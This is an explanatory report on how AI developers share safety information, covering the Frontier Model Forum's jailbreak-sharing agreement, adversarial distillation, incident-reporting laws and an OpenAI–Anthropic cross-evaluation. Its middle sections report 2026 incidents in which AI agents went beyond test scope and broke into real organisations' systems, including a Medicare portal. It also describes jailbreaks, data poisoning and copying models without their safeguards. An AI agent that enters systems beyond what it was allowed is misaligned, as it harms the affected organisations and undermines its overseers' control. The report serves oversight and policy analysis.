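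*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) examined how uncertainty about "dangerous" climate change affects the prospects for cooperation. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg varied the amount of uncertainty. They put players in groups of ten and gave each player €31, including €11 for buying poker chips. A player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. Players could make non-binding proposals and pledges before they contributed.

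When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, 80 per cent of the groups reached it. Other groups knew only that the threshold lay within a certain range, with every value equally likely. When the range was 145 to 155, 40 per cent of the groups succeeded. None did when it was 140 to 160, 135 to 165 or 100 to 200. Each version had only ten groups, so the percentages are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

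The prices explain why a fairly small range was enough to stop cooperation. Within a range of 20, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by about one in twenty, which is worth €0.75 to the buyer. Adding the €0.05 return gives €0.80, less than the €1 an expensive chip costs. Within a range of 10, the same chip is worth about €1.55. Players who consider only their own money will therefore buy it when the range is 10 and refuse it when the range is 20. Barrett and Dannenberg set out to test this dividing line.

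In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six play a longer game, contributing over ten rounds. Of the groups that knew the threshold was $120, 90 per cent reached it. When the threshold could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30 per cent contributed $120. The share was 40 per cent among groups that received a warning halfway through narrowing the range to $84 to $156, and 70 per cent when the warning narrowed it to $108 to $132. With ten groups per version, the improvement to 70 per cent was not statistically significant.

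Mengesha argues that frontier AI has the same weakness, because companies disagree about what level of risk is unacceptable and can't see how others would respond. The comparison is useful but inexact. Companies get some private benefit from safety work, whereas a player loses money on an expensive poker chip unless it prevents the disaster. The players also knew the range, while no one can confidently state a comparable one for AI. The experiments give developers a reason to work out together which test results should count as dangerous. They also suggest that a slightly better estimate may change very little, since cooperation recovered only when the uncertainty had become small.

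### What a developer tells a government

A developer has different reasons for caution when it shares information with a government. A confidential file may leak to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service once it leaves the company. A memo warning officials about a flaw may later help an injured person prove in court that the company knew about it. Officials may also require every company to run a test that one company described voluntarily, and penalize those that fail. A developer that shares the same information with rivals may also fear antitrust action.

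Mengesha observes that companies also resist written rules about when they will stop or slow down, because ambiguity preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. Some reasons for secrecy are better, and Askell and colleagues accept that a developer may rightly withhold private data, code tied to its own infrastructure, and systems that others could easily misuse.

A developer that shares information despite these fears can gain expertise it lacks, such as a government's knowledge of weapons. It can also gain credibility, since customers give more weight to a statement by public scientists than to the company's own assurance. Sharing can also influence the rules. Askell and colleagues warn that regulators who cannot judge how risky a system is may be too strict or too lenient. A developer with strong safeguards has a reason to show officials its evidence, because needlessly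 strict rules would hurt it, while one with weak safeguards may prefer to keep officials uncertain. Governments that rely on voluntary sharing will therefore probably hear most from the companies with the strongest safeguards.

A careful company may even want a government to compel its rivals to be careful too. Microsoft asked for rules on facial recognition that would oblige companies to invest in preventing misuse. Without such rules, a company that paid for safeguards would compete with others that did not. In the earlier payoff table, such a rule lowers the taker's reward, so everyone else loses less by being cautious.

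Governments learn more if they promise not to punish companies for what they voluntarily disclose, but a broad promise would protect a company that has behaved badly. If officials broke the promise to win a single case, companies might stop reporting candidly for years. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and agencies file plans for what they would do in specified emergencies. Companies with good plans could receive lighter regulation, access to public computing power or government contracts, and a company that failed to act on its plan would forfeit a bond. These rewards would give a company a reason to disclose even if it doesn't expect its rivals to do the same.

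### When safety itself sells

Competition can also reward safety. Customers may pay more for a system they trust, a scandal can ruin a reputation, and an insurer can charge a careless company more or refuse to cover it. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early. Askell and colleagues argue that they still don't compete by abandoning safety, because regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe products expensive for the firms that sell them.

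These pressures work only if somebody can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. Most buyers cannot examine a large AI model, and waiting for accidents is a poor way to learn about rare disasters. Many of the victims may not be customers, so their losses don't reduce sales. A very large accident could cost more than the company or its insurer could pay, which gives the company less reason to prevent the losses beyond that amount. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) therefore recommends enforceable minimum standards, with a market that rewards companies for exceeding them. It argues that voluntary codes are only as strong as their weakest participant and that nobody enforces them.

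Rewards for safety can also discourage sharing. If customers choose A because its model is harder to misuse, the method that makes it so is a trade secret, and A would lose that advantage by giving it to B. In the payoff table, the taker's payoff rises from 3 towards 5. Companies have more reason to share when an incident at one would hurt them all, for instance if a terrorist used B's model to make a weapon and governments restricted every developer's products in response. Methods for preventing such misuse should therefore be easier to share than methods that make a product more dependable in everyday use.

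## Rivals exchanging warnings: the Frontier Model Forum agreement

Six American companies have agreed to tell each other about ways people could misuse or attack their most capable models. They share this information through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they fund and govern. The Forum calls the agreement the first of its kind, but it has published more about what members may share than about what they have shared.

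### The Forum and its members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023. Their joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, listed its tasks as supporting safety research, identifying good practices and setting up secure ways for companies and governments to exchange information about risks. The Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta had joined, and it still had six members in June 2026.

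A company that wants to join must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, it must also publish guidelines for handling serious risks, have safety reviews that could delay or stop a release, support outside research, and help fund the Forum for at least three years. Members' fees pay for the Forum. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal year 2024 and $3 million for fiscal year 2025. That is about half a million dollars per member. Each company has one seat on the board, and four of the six board members have job titles in policy or corporate affairs.

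When the Forum began, *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members of what may be...* (Confino, 2023) described it as possibly the first true AI lobby. The Forum has the same US tax status as trade associations, but it states on *Our mission* that it does not lobby. It does comment on draft government guidance, so it has some influence on policy even if it never lobbies legislators. It doesn't write binding rules for its members, and The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that three of them want a separate body for standards.

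The most obvious absentee from the Forum is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI and the chip maker Nvidia were among the six companies that signed a White House accord on AI safety in September 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, but neither appears among the Forum's members. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are not members either. A warning shared through the Forum about a flaw common to all large models will therefore not reach several companies whose models may have it.

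### What members may share

The Forum announced the agreement on 28 March 2025. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum's staff had spent the previous year working with the members' experts and lawyers to settle what companies could share and what legal protection they needed. They also tried out some early briefings. The Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies about several jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model past its safeguards) that Anthropic had published, and about OpenAI's published reports on malicious users.

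The agreement covers three kinds of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards or make it malfunction. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might, for example, share technical traces of a group that tried to break into its servers. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack.

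Members will probably share information about vulnerabilities more freely than about dangerous capabilities. The weakness behind a jailbreak probably exists in rivals' models too, but reporting a dangerous capability also reveals progress, which can intensify a race.

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Forum's 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. For example, a company may use a jailbreak shared by a rival to test its own model, improve its monitoring or create training examples that close a known safety gap. It may not use the jailbreak to improve its product in other ways.

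In the previous section's payoff table, this rule lowers the reward for taking information without giving any. But it is hard to enforce, because engineers cannot unlearn what they have learned about a rival's model, and the Forum has not published how it would detect or penalize a breach.

### One jailbreak from discovery to recipient

Suppose a tester at one of the six companies finds a prompt that gets the company's model to write working attack code, and the company suspects the prompt also works on its rivals' models.

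A member company that finds a jailbreak enabling advanced cyberattacks first has to decide whether to tell the other members. The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum has published no deadline for sharing and no requirement to share any particular finding. The jailbreak would qualify because the agreement covers advanced cyber threats. One that only made the model swear presumably would not, because members limited the agreement to serious risks to national security and public safety.

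The company might also want to tell the others how urgent the problem is. The Forum has since released a common scale for this purpose in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. An assessor scores a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, and how easy it is to use and to discover. Without such a scale, one company might spend a week fixing a jailbreak that another would consider trivial. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors reach similar ratings and has invited public comments until 21 December 2026. It has not said whether members must rate the jailbreaks they share.

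The company then sends the jailbreak through a private channel that the Forum maintains. The Forum says it has set up legal and technical arrangements that keep exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It has not published who receives the submission, whether its staff check that the jailbreak works, whether recipients learn which company sent it, or how long the process takes.

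Only member companies can receive the warning, and the Forum aims to bring together each company's teams working on the problem. It isn't public whether all five other members get every warning or whether the sender can choose among them. The recipients may use the jailbreak in any of the nine permitted ways. But the published terms don't require them to test it, fix their models or reply, so the sender may never find out whether its warning helped.

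The warning also does not automatically reach a government. A developer can brief officials separately, but the Frontier Model Forum said in slides it presented at a workshop in May 2026 that it is "not involved in mandatory incident reporting". The Forum argues that companies would share less if sharing could trigger a legal duty to report.

### What the members have exchanged

The Forum first reported results in February 2026. Its *Progress Update* claims that members have successfully shared the kinds of information the agreement covers, and that this has supported their efforts to make their models safer. Its examples are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They don't include dangerous capabilities, although the Forum implies that members have shared information in all three of the agreement's categories.

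Members also used what they had learned to prepare guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. A question about how a virus infects cells, for example, might come from a student or from someone planning an attack. Refusing all such questions annoys customers, but answering all of them may help an attacker. Shared test cases would let each company check which of these questions its own model answers and which it refuses.

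In May 2026 the Forum added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Chris Meserole, its executive director, gave written evidence to a US House subcommittee the next month. His *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026) confirms that all six members had joined the agreement and describes the sharing mechanism as successfully established.

These are the Forum's own claims about an arrangement that its members pay for. It has not published how many warnings members have exchanged, how many each company sent or how quickly anybody acted on them, and it has not named a flaw that a company fixed because of a warning. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, concluded in November 2025 that details of the agreement's implementation and use were unclear, and the later statements clarify little.

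Some of this secrecy is sensible, because publishing a working jailbreak would help the people the companies want to stop. A simple count of warnings could also mislead, since one about a serious weakness is more useful than a hundred trivial ones, and Meserole wants sharing channels to favour useful information over volume. But the Forum could, for example, report how many serious jailbreaks members had shared and how many recipients had fixed them within a month, without describing any of the jailbreaks. Until it publishes something like this, outsiders have to take the channel's usefulness on trust.

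### Is stopping copycats safety work?

The best outside evidence that companies use the Forum to exchange warnings concerns adversarial distillation, a threat to their business as well as to safety. Distillation means training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The Forum's issue brief *Adversarial Distillation* uses the term for copying in which outsiders gain covert or indirect access to a model's outputs, often in breach of the developer's terms of use.

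In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors copying their models. Two days later, *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, described the exchange as a plan the companies had announced, a stronger claim than Bloomberg's sourcing supports.

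The companies had already complained publicly. In February, OpenAI wrote to a congressional committee that focuses on competition with China, and Anthropic published a report on distillation attacks on the same day as the Forum's brief. Both companies accused DeepSeek of copying their models, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think-tank paper that argues for government action.

Companies have reason to want their rivals' help because copying is hard to recognise. Someone who asks a model to solve a difficult physics problem and explain each step may be a student or collecting training data. If one company works out how a copying operation phrases its requests and shares this, the others can search their own records for the same pattern. None of the three companies has published what details it passes on.

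Distillation raises a safety concern because it can copy a model's abilities without its safeguards. A developer may spend months teaching a model to refuse requests for attack code, but a second model trained on its programming answers can learn to program well without learning to refuse. Meserole told Congress that foreign rivals could use such copies to speed up their own AI development, and that state-linked groups could then use the results against the United States. If the developer of a copy releases it openly, criminals anywhere can run it without any company monitoring for misuse.

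This argument is sound, but it explains only part of what the companies object to. If a Chinese company copied an American model's programming skill and then trained the copy to refuse dangerous requests as reliably as the original, most of the danger from ordinary criminals would be gone. The American company would still want to stop the copying, because the copier would be selling a cheap substitute for a product that was expensive to develop. A developer could also create the same danger without distillation, by training an equally capable model and releasing it without safeguards.

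The exchange of warnings therefore serves both safety and the companies' business interests. The safety argument is strongest when the copied skill is dangerous and the copier drops the safeguards, as could happen with advanced programming or biology. It is much weaker for a model that writes good marketing material. The Forum distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation largely by permission, which matters to the company that owns the teacher model but is a poor guide to how dangerous the student model will be.

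All three companies would have reason to join this exchange even if they cared only about profit, because each loses money to the same copiers and gives up little by warning a rival about them. The April report shows that fierce competitors can share information through the Forum, but it is weak evidence that they would do so when only the public was at risk.

### What makes banks share

Banks have been exchanging warnings about cyberattacks for much longer. Their main American organisation for sharing them, the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), dates from 1999 and now has thousands of members worldwide. A bank can submit a report without giving its name to the other members, so it can warn them about an attack without revealing that it was a victim. The centre's analysts examine the reports and turn them into alerts, which are especially useful to small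 banks with few security staff.

The law also helps. In 2014 the US antitrust authorities said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from some lawsuits. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal commentary, describes the 2014 statement as a useful model for AI companies but notes that it doesn't necessarily settle whether they may coordinate on their models' capabilities or release dates.

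The Forum has only part of this legal protection. Much of what it calls vulnerabilities and threats resembles the technical information that banks exchange, but capabilities of concern are closer to the subjects the 2014 statement leaves open. Members have a contract that their lawyers helped design, but Meserole still asked Congress in June 2026 for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. He said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

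Anonymity would be difficult to provide in a group of six, because a jailbreak often contains clues about the model it was found on, and the other five companies could make a good guess at who sent the warning. Named warnings also let members see who contributes, and they may stop helping a company that only takes. A body with thousands of members can tolerate many that rarely report anything, but the Forum would have little to exchange if even three of its six members stayed silent.

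The Forum also has no publicly described team of analysts who check and combine warnings. This may not matter much to Google or Microsoft, which have large security departments. But the Forum plans to try sharing information with AI companies outside its membership, and a small developer might not have anyone who could turn unexplained jailbreaks into better safeguards.

### Networking with a contract

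The agreement is mostly networking on Himmelman's scale, because no published term requires recipients of information to change anything they do. It is unusually formal for networking because the members wanted protection against leaks, commercial use of the information and antitrust claims before they shared anything.

Some of the members' work goes beyond exchanging warnings. They prepared the dual-use guidance and the jailbreak scale together, and any companies that now use these to decide what their models may answer, or which flaws to fix first, are coordinating. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also coordinating against distillation if each has changed its monitoring to catch the same copiers. The members cooperate on a small scale by pooling money to run the Forum and its research fund, but nothing public suggests that they lend each other staff or open their models to one another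 under this agreement.

The Forum's plan to distribute safety tools beyond its members could become capacity building if the recipients learned to use them to find flaws on their own. A smaller change would make the warning system itself a case of coordinating. The members could promise to test every jailbreak they receive on their own models and tell the sender the results.

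## When the affected party is not told: the incidents of 2026

The Forum's channel carries warnings between companies that know each other. Several times in 2026, developers had to tell strangers that an AI model had broken into their computer systems. Nobody had decided beforehand whom to tell, how, or how soon.

### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June 2026, an AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) entered a non-public part of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent ran on an unreleased OpenAI model. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, the agent was researching public medical spending, and OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

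OpenAI learned of the access in August, while searching its records for incidents similar to its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the company notified the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address. Staff checked that inbox only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

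OpenAI sent the email 84 days after the access, and an inbox that staff check daily adds about a day. OpenAI found out in August but has not published the exact date, so at least 44 days passed before it discovered the access, and it then took between 10 and 40 days to send the notice. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have shortened only the second, smaller part of the delay. Shortening the first part would have required better monitoring of the agents.

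Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that the company wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He also thought that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Both habits are sensible when engineers are fixing an ordinary bug, but the owner of a breached system needs to close the gap and save its own records, and it can start without a full explanation.

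Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. He said the company now notifies affected parties even when it doesn't fully understand what happened. Real-time monitoring, he said, had allowed it to tell the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents and was spending over US$500,000 a day searching its records for other incidents.

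The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a rapid review of the case, which produced 18 recommendations. On 10 November the government accepted all of them and said it would require frontier AI companies to report incidents and would set up a regulator to enforce this. According to Information Age, the government has not released the full review, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason. The Australian Federal Police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

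### Four developers and one contractor

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Two days later, this prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during testing, the earliest in April. The tests involved in the break-ins took place in an environment that belonged to Irregular, a small Israeli company that tests models' hacking skills before release.

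The tests asked models to attack invented companies on a simulated network. The environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, and one invented company shared its name with a real web domain, so some models attacked real companies. Irregular told its other affected customers, OpenAI, Google and Meta, in late July.

Britain's AI Security Institute had similar trouble in tests where it had deliberately allowed internet access. OpenAI (2026) gives the dates for its own model in both sets of tests. "Unknown" in the table marks a date that nobody has made public.

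| Incident | Event | Developer knew | Affected party learned | Public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | August, day unknown | 10 September | Late September | 84 days from event to notice, 10 to 40 of them after OpenAI knew |
| OpenAI, New South Wales | Unknown | Unknown | Within 48 hours | By 6 October | At most 2 days, starting point unknown |
| Anthropic, Irregular's tests | From April | 24 July | 27 July for two organisations, unknown for the third | 30 July | About 3 to 4 months from the earliest event, 3 days after Anthropic knew |
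| OpenAI, Irregular's tests | Unknown | 29 July | Unknown | 4 August | 6 days from knowledge to publication |
| Meta, Irregular's tests | Unknown | Late July | Unknown | First week of August | Under 2 weeks from knowledge to publication |
| Google, Irregular's tests | May | Late July | Unknown | 18 September | About 7 weeks from knowledge to publication |
| OpenAI, British institute's tests | 25 to 28 July | 3 August | Unknown | 4 August | 6 days for the institute to tell OpenAI, 1 more to publication |

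The break-ins went unnoticed for months, but Anthropic contacted the three organisations within three days of identifying them. One reason for the delay is that the records of a hacking test are full of attacks even when the test goes to plan. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* adds that the break-ins occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected anything either.

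Google made sure that the three companies whose systems its model had entered were told, but saw no need for a public statement because the model had done them no damage. Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea* reports this from the Guardian's coverage and credits the Wall Street Journal with revealing the case. Google's reason applies to the three companies, which could check their own systems once they knew, but not to other organisations that run hacking tests, which could have checked their internet connections if Google had made the case public.

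Irregular knew about all four developers before any outsider did. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would not go into details when a reporter asked on 7 August whether the fault had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Google had already known for at least a week. Irregular later said it had timed its report to follow its customers' statements, out of respect for their processes. A contractor has good commercial reasons to let customers speak first, but this meant the public did not learn how far the problem reached until the slowest customer had spoken.

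Irregular also maintains that the cases were one issue arising from a single test scenario. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) accepts much of this and treats the episode more as a failure to manage a supplier than as evidence about what the models can do. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected in The Record that a shared cause does not make several incidents one. Anthropic's account supports him, since its three incidents came from three different scenarios. It is reasonable to count one issue when deciding what to repair, but each organisation that a model entered is a separate case when deciding whom to notify.

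### Would earlier warnings have prevented repeats?

A warning between developers could have helped only if somebody had noticed the first break-in, and nobody checked until July. Anthropic dates its earliest incident to April, and Google dates its own to May. If Anthropic or Irregular had examined the April records at once and alerted the other customers, Irregular could have closed the connection before Google's test. Constantin dates all the incidents to May, which would leave much less time for a warning.

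The companies then shared information quickly. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days after that. This sequence is the best available evidence that warnings help companies detect break-ins, because one company's report led others to find break-ins that had gone unnoticed for up to three months. It is harder to say whether a warning also prevented further break-ins, though Irregular disabled the faulty test and, according to an unnamed source cited by Semafor, later cut off internet access for all the models it tests.

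The British institute's case shows that a warning does little if the recipient carries on as before. The institute began its test on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, with internet access on and the models' hacking safeguards off, because it wanted conditions close to those of a real attack. It found 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving OpenAI's model. The institute had named the systems that were out of bounds but had not told the agents how they could use the open internet. For the warning to help, the two organisations would have had to move from networking to coordinating on Himmelman's scale, with the institute changing its rules for agents in response to what OpenAI had learned.

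A note about Irregular's faulty connection would probably not have prevented the Medicare breach, which happened in OpenAI's own evaluation. A broader warning in May that agents were attacking real websites might have led OpenAI to watch its agents more closely before June, but this is conjecture.

Nobody has published evidence that the developers used the Frontier Model Forum's channel for these incidents. The news reached OpenAI, Google and Meta through the contractor they shared. A fault in a supplier's test environment also doesn't clearly fit any of the three kinds of information the Forum's agreement covers.

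### Sharing, reporting and responding

Two months before the Hugging Face attack, the Frontier Model Forum published a brief that distinguishes three activities people often confuse. Information sharing is ongoing and runs in several directions among companies, researchers and governments. Incident reporting happens after a specific event, within a set period, and runs one way, usually from a company to a regulator or oversight body. Incident response begins as soon as somebody identifies an incident. It aims to contain and repair the damage, and involves the developer's own teams and the affected parties. The brief describes the direction of response as dependent on context, while the Forum's workshop slides from two days later describe it as running two or more ways.

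Anthropic was sharing information when it published its findings and urged other labs to review their tests. OpenAI's email to Services Australia, the agency that operates Medicare, is harder to classify. The agency is a government body, but it received the email as the victim of the breach, and no law required OpenAI to send it. The Forum lists affected parties only under incident response, so by its definitions the email belongs in that category. If a law only required companies to report to a regulator, a company could comply fully while the organisation whose system its model had entered still knew nothing about the breach.

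The Forum warns against deadlines that assume a company has already worked out the cause, because they would produce unreliable reports. OpenAI, one of its members, waited for more facts in the Medicare case, and Kwon concluded that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". A law can address both concerns by requiring two reports. In the first, the company would state which system the model entered, when, and whom to call. It could send the second, on the causes, weeks later.

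The Forum also warns that a duty to report doesn't give the recipient the ability to respond. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, made a similar complaint about the government's plan. Its chief executive asked where the trained people were who would investigate incidents and test models.

### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report certain incidents. Australia has so far announced only an outline.

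| | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Death or injury from theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from loss of control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case |
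| New York, from January 2027 | Broadly the same kinds of incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Australia, proposed | Undecided; the rapid review suggests misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents | "Rapidly" | The Australian government |

The Medicare breach would probably not have triggered either state's reporting duty. California limits "catastrophic risk" to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Reading some health statistics hurt nobody, and no published account describes the agent deceiving OpenAI in the way that would trigger the duty. Even if the duty had applied, the report would have gone to an office in California. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could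 choose whether to notify the victims of such breaches, and said they would welcome a law.

The Australian plan would apply to frontier AI companies that want to operate in the country. According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Piper Alderman, these companies would have to keep security controls in place throughout development and use, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents, publish their safety frameworks and respond to new standards. The regulator would get technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute and could impose significant penalties.

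Most of the difficult choices remain open, including which companies and incidents the law will cover, what "rapidly" means, and how large the penalties will be. The government expects to bring the law to parliament in 2027. If the law follows the review, it will require reports of a wider range of incidents than the American states do, including breaches like the one at Medicare. But a report to the government would have warned Medicare only because Medicare is a government agency. An Australian hospital or shop would need a separate right to be told.

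### Does a duty to report discourage candour?

The usual objection to reporting duties is that companies fear penalties, which already makes them wary of briefing officials. For this reason, the Forum wants minor incidents and near misses to go through voluntary channels. A duty that begins when a company discovers an incident also makes searching risky. OpenAI spends a great deal on looking through old records and could be fined for every break-in it finds, while a company that doesn't look has nothing to report.

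A company is most tempted to stay silent when victims can't detect the breach themselves. Suppose a hidden break-in has a one-in-twenty chance of being discovered, and the fine for hiding it is $10 million. The expected cost of silence is then $500,000. A company that expects a report to cost it $2 million in penalties and lost contracts would save money by saying nothing. Reporting becomes cheaper if its cost falls below $500,000, or if the fine for hiding the break-in rises above $40 million.

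Australia already has "limited use" protections, which reduce the legal risk of reporting an incident. They restrict when authorities can use what a company discloses about an incident in enforcement action against that company. Authorities can still investigate the company's conduct by other means. The parliamentary committee recommended extending these protections to frontier AI companies. Piper Alderman notes that the government's announcement did not mention this, although the government has accepted the review's recommendation to explore similar protections. The existing idea concerns voluntary disclosure, so the new law would have to specify whether it also covers mandatory reports.

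The question is more pressing because the review also suggested a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. A developer could be prosecuted if its model caused harm and it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Without protection for reports, a company that told the government about a break-in might be providing evidence for its own prosecution.

Limited-use protection answers much of the objection, but it gives a company no reason to look for incidents. A duty to keep and regularly review records of what agents do would help with that. The objection also depends on companies being candid when nobody compels them, and in 2026 their candor varied a good deal. Anthropic went public within a week of identifying its incidents, Google did so after the press had the story, and OpenAI waited weeks to tell Medicare's operator.

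### Plans filed in advance

Mengesha recommends that the parties decide how they will respond to an incident before it happens. Developers' safety policies focus on preventing harm and specify when a company will test a model further or delay its release. They cover in much less detail how companies, government agencies and operators of essential services will act together if prevention fails. Mengesha calls this the coordination gap. The parties have no shared vocabulary for failures that cross from one field to another and no agreed order in which to alert people, and they don't know how the others would act.

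He wants his public registry of emergency plans, the Scenario Response Registry, to close this gap. An independent panel with a changing membership would write a set of scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file "if-then" plans in a standard format, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would compare the plans, point out gaps and overlaps, and use drills and real incidents to improve the scenarios. Outsiders might see the scenarios while the plans stayed restricted.

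Part of the idea comes from public health, where the International Health Regulations require countries to report signs of an outbreak within a fixed time, even while much remains uncertain. Mengesha thinks a useful registry could start small, with some scenarios, a few willing participants, regular exercises and a body to review the participants' plans. He says it could fail if the scenarios miss the emergency that occurs, if companies file plans they don't intend to follow, or if everyone mistakes a filed plan for real preparation.

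In the Medicare case, the relevant scenario would have been an agent entering a foreign government's computer system. OpenAI's plan would have had to name who sends the first notice and within how many hours, so its staff would not have had to decide in August whether to wait for more facts. The Australian plan would have had to name a duty officer and say who informs ministers. A reviewer comparing the two plans might well have noticed that OpenAI's ended with a technical contact and Australia's began with an inbox that staff opened once a day.

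The registry could therefore have removed most of the 10 to 40 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email. It would not have shortened the 44 days or more before the discovery unless the plans also committed OpenAI to checking its agents' records. The panel would also have had to think of this scenario by June 2026, when nobody had yet reported a similar case. The panel could now use the recorded case as a scenario, and OpenAI and Services Australia could rehearse it without waiting for the new law.

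## Two rivals testing each other's models: OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, a year before the break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI called the exercise the first of its kind. It went further than exchanging warnings, because each company let a direct competitor look for faults in its models and publish what it found.

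### How the exchange worked

The testing took place in June and early July. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company also reported how its own models did on the same tests.

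All six models were already on sale. The testers used the public API, through which software developers send requests to a model. Each company relaxed some of the safety filters outside its models, so the other could see how a model itself responds to a request for a bomb recipe. The results therefore don't describe products such as ChatGPT, which have extra instructions and filters.

Each company selected from its own in-house tests, most of which put a model in a difficult, invented situation. The tests were meant to find out what a model might attempt if it had the chance, not how often it misbehaves in ordinary use. The companies exchanged results before publication to catch misunderstandings about how to use each other's models. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research helped arrange the exercise.

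### What OpenAI found in Claude

Claude was good at following the instructions of the business deploying it when a user pushed against them. In one test, a user tried to trick the model into revealing a password it was supposed to keep secret, and Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores. In longer conversations where users tried to talk a model out of its instructions, the Claude models did slightly better than o3 and clearly better than OpenAI's other models.

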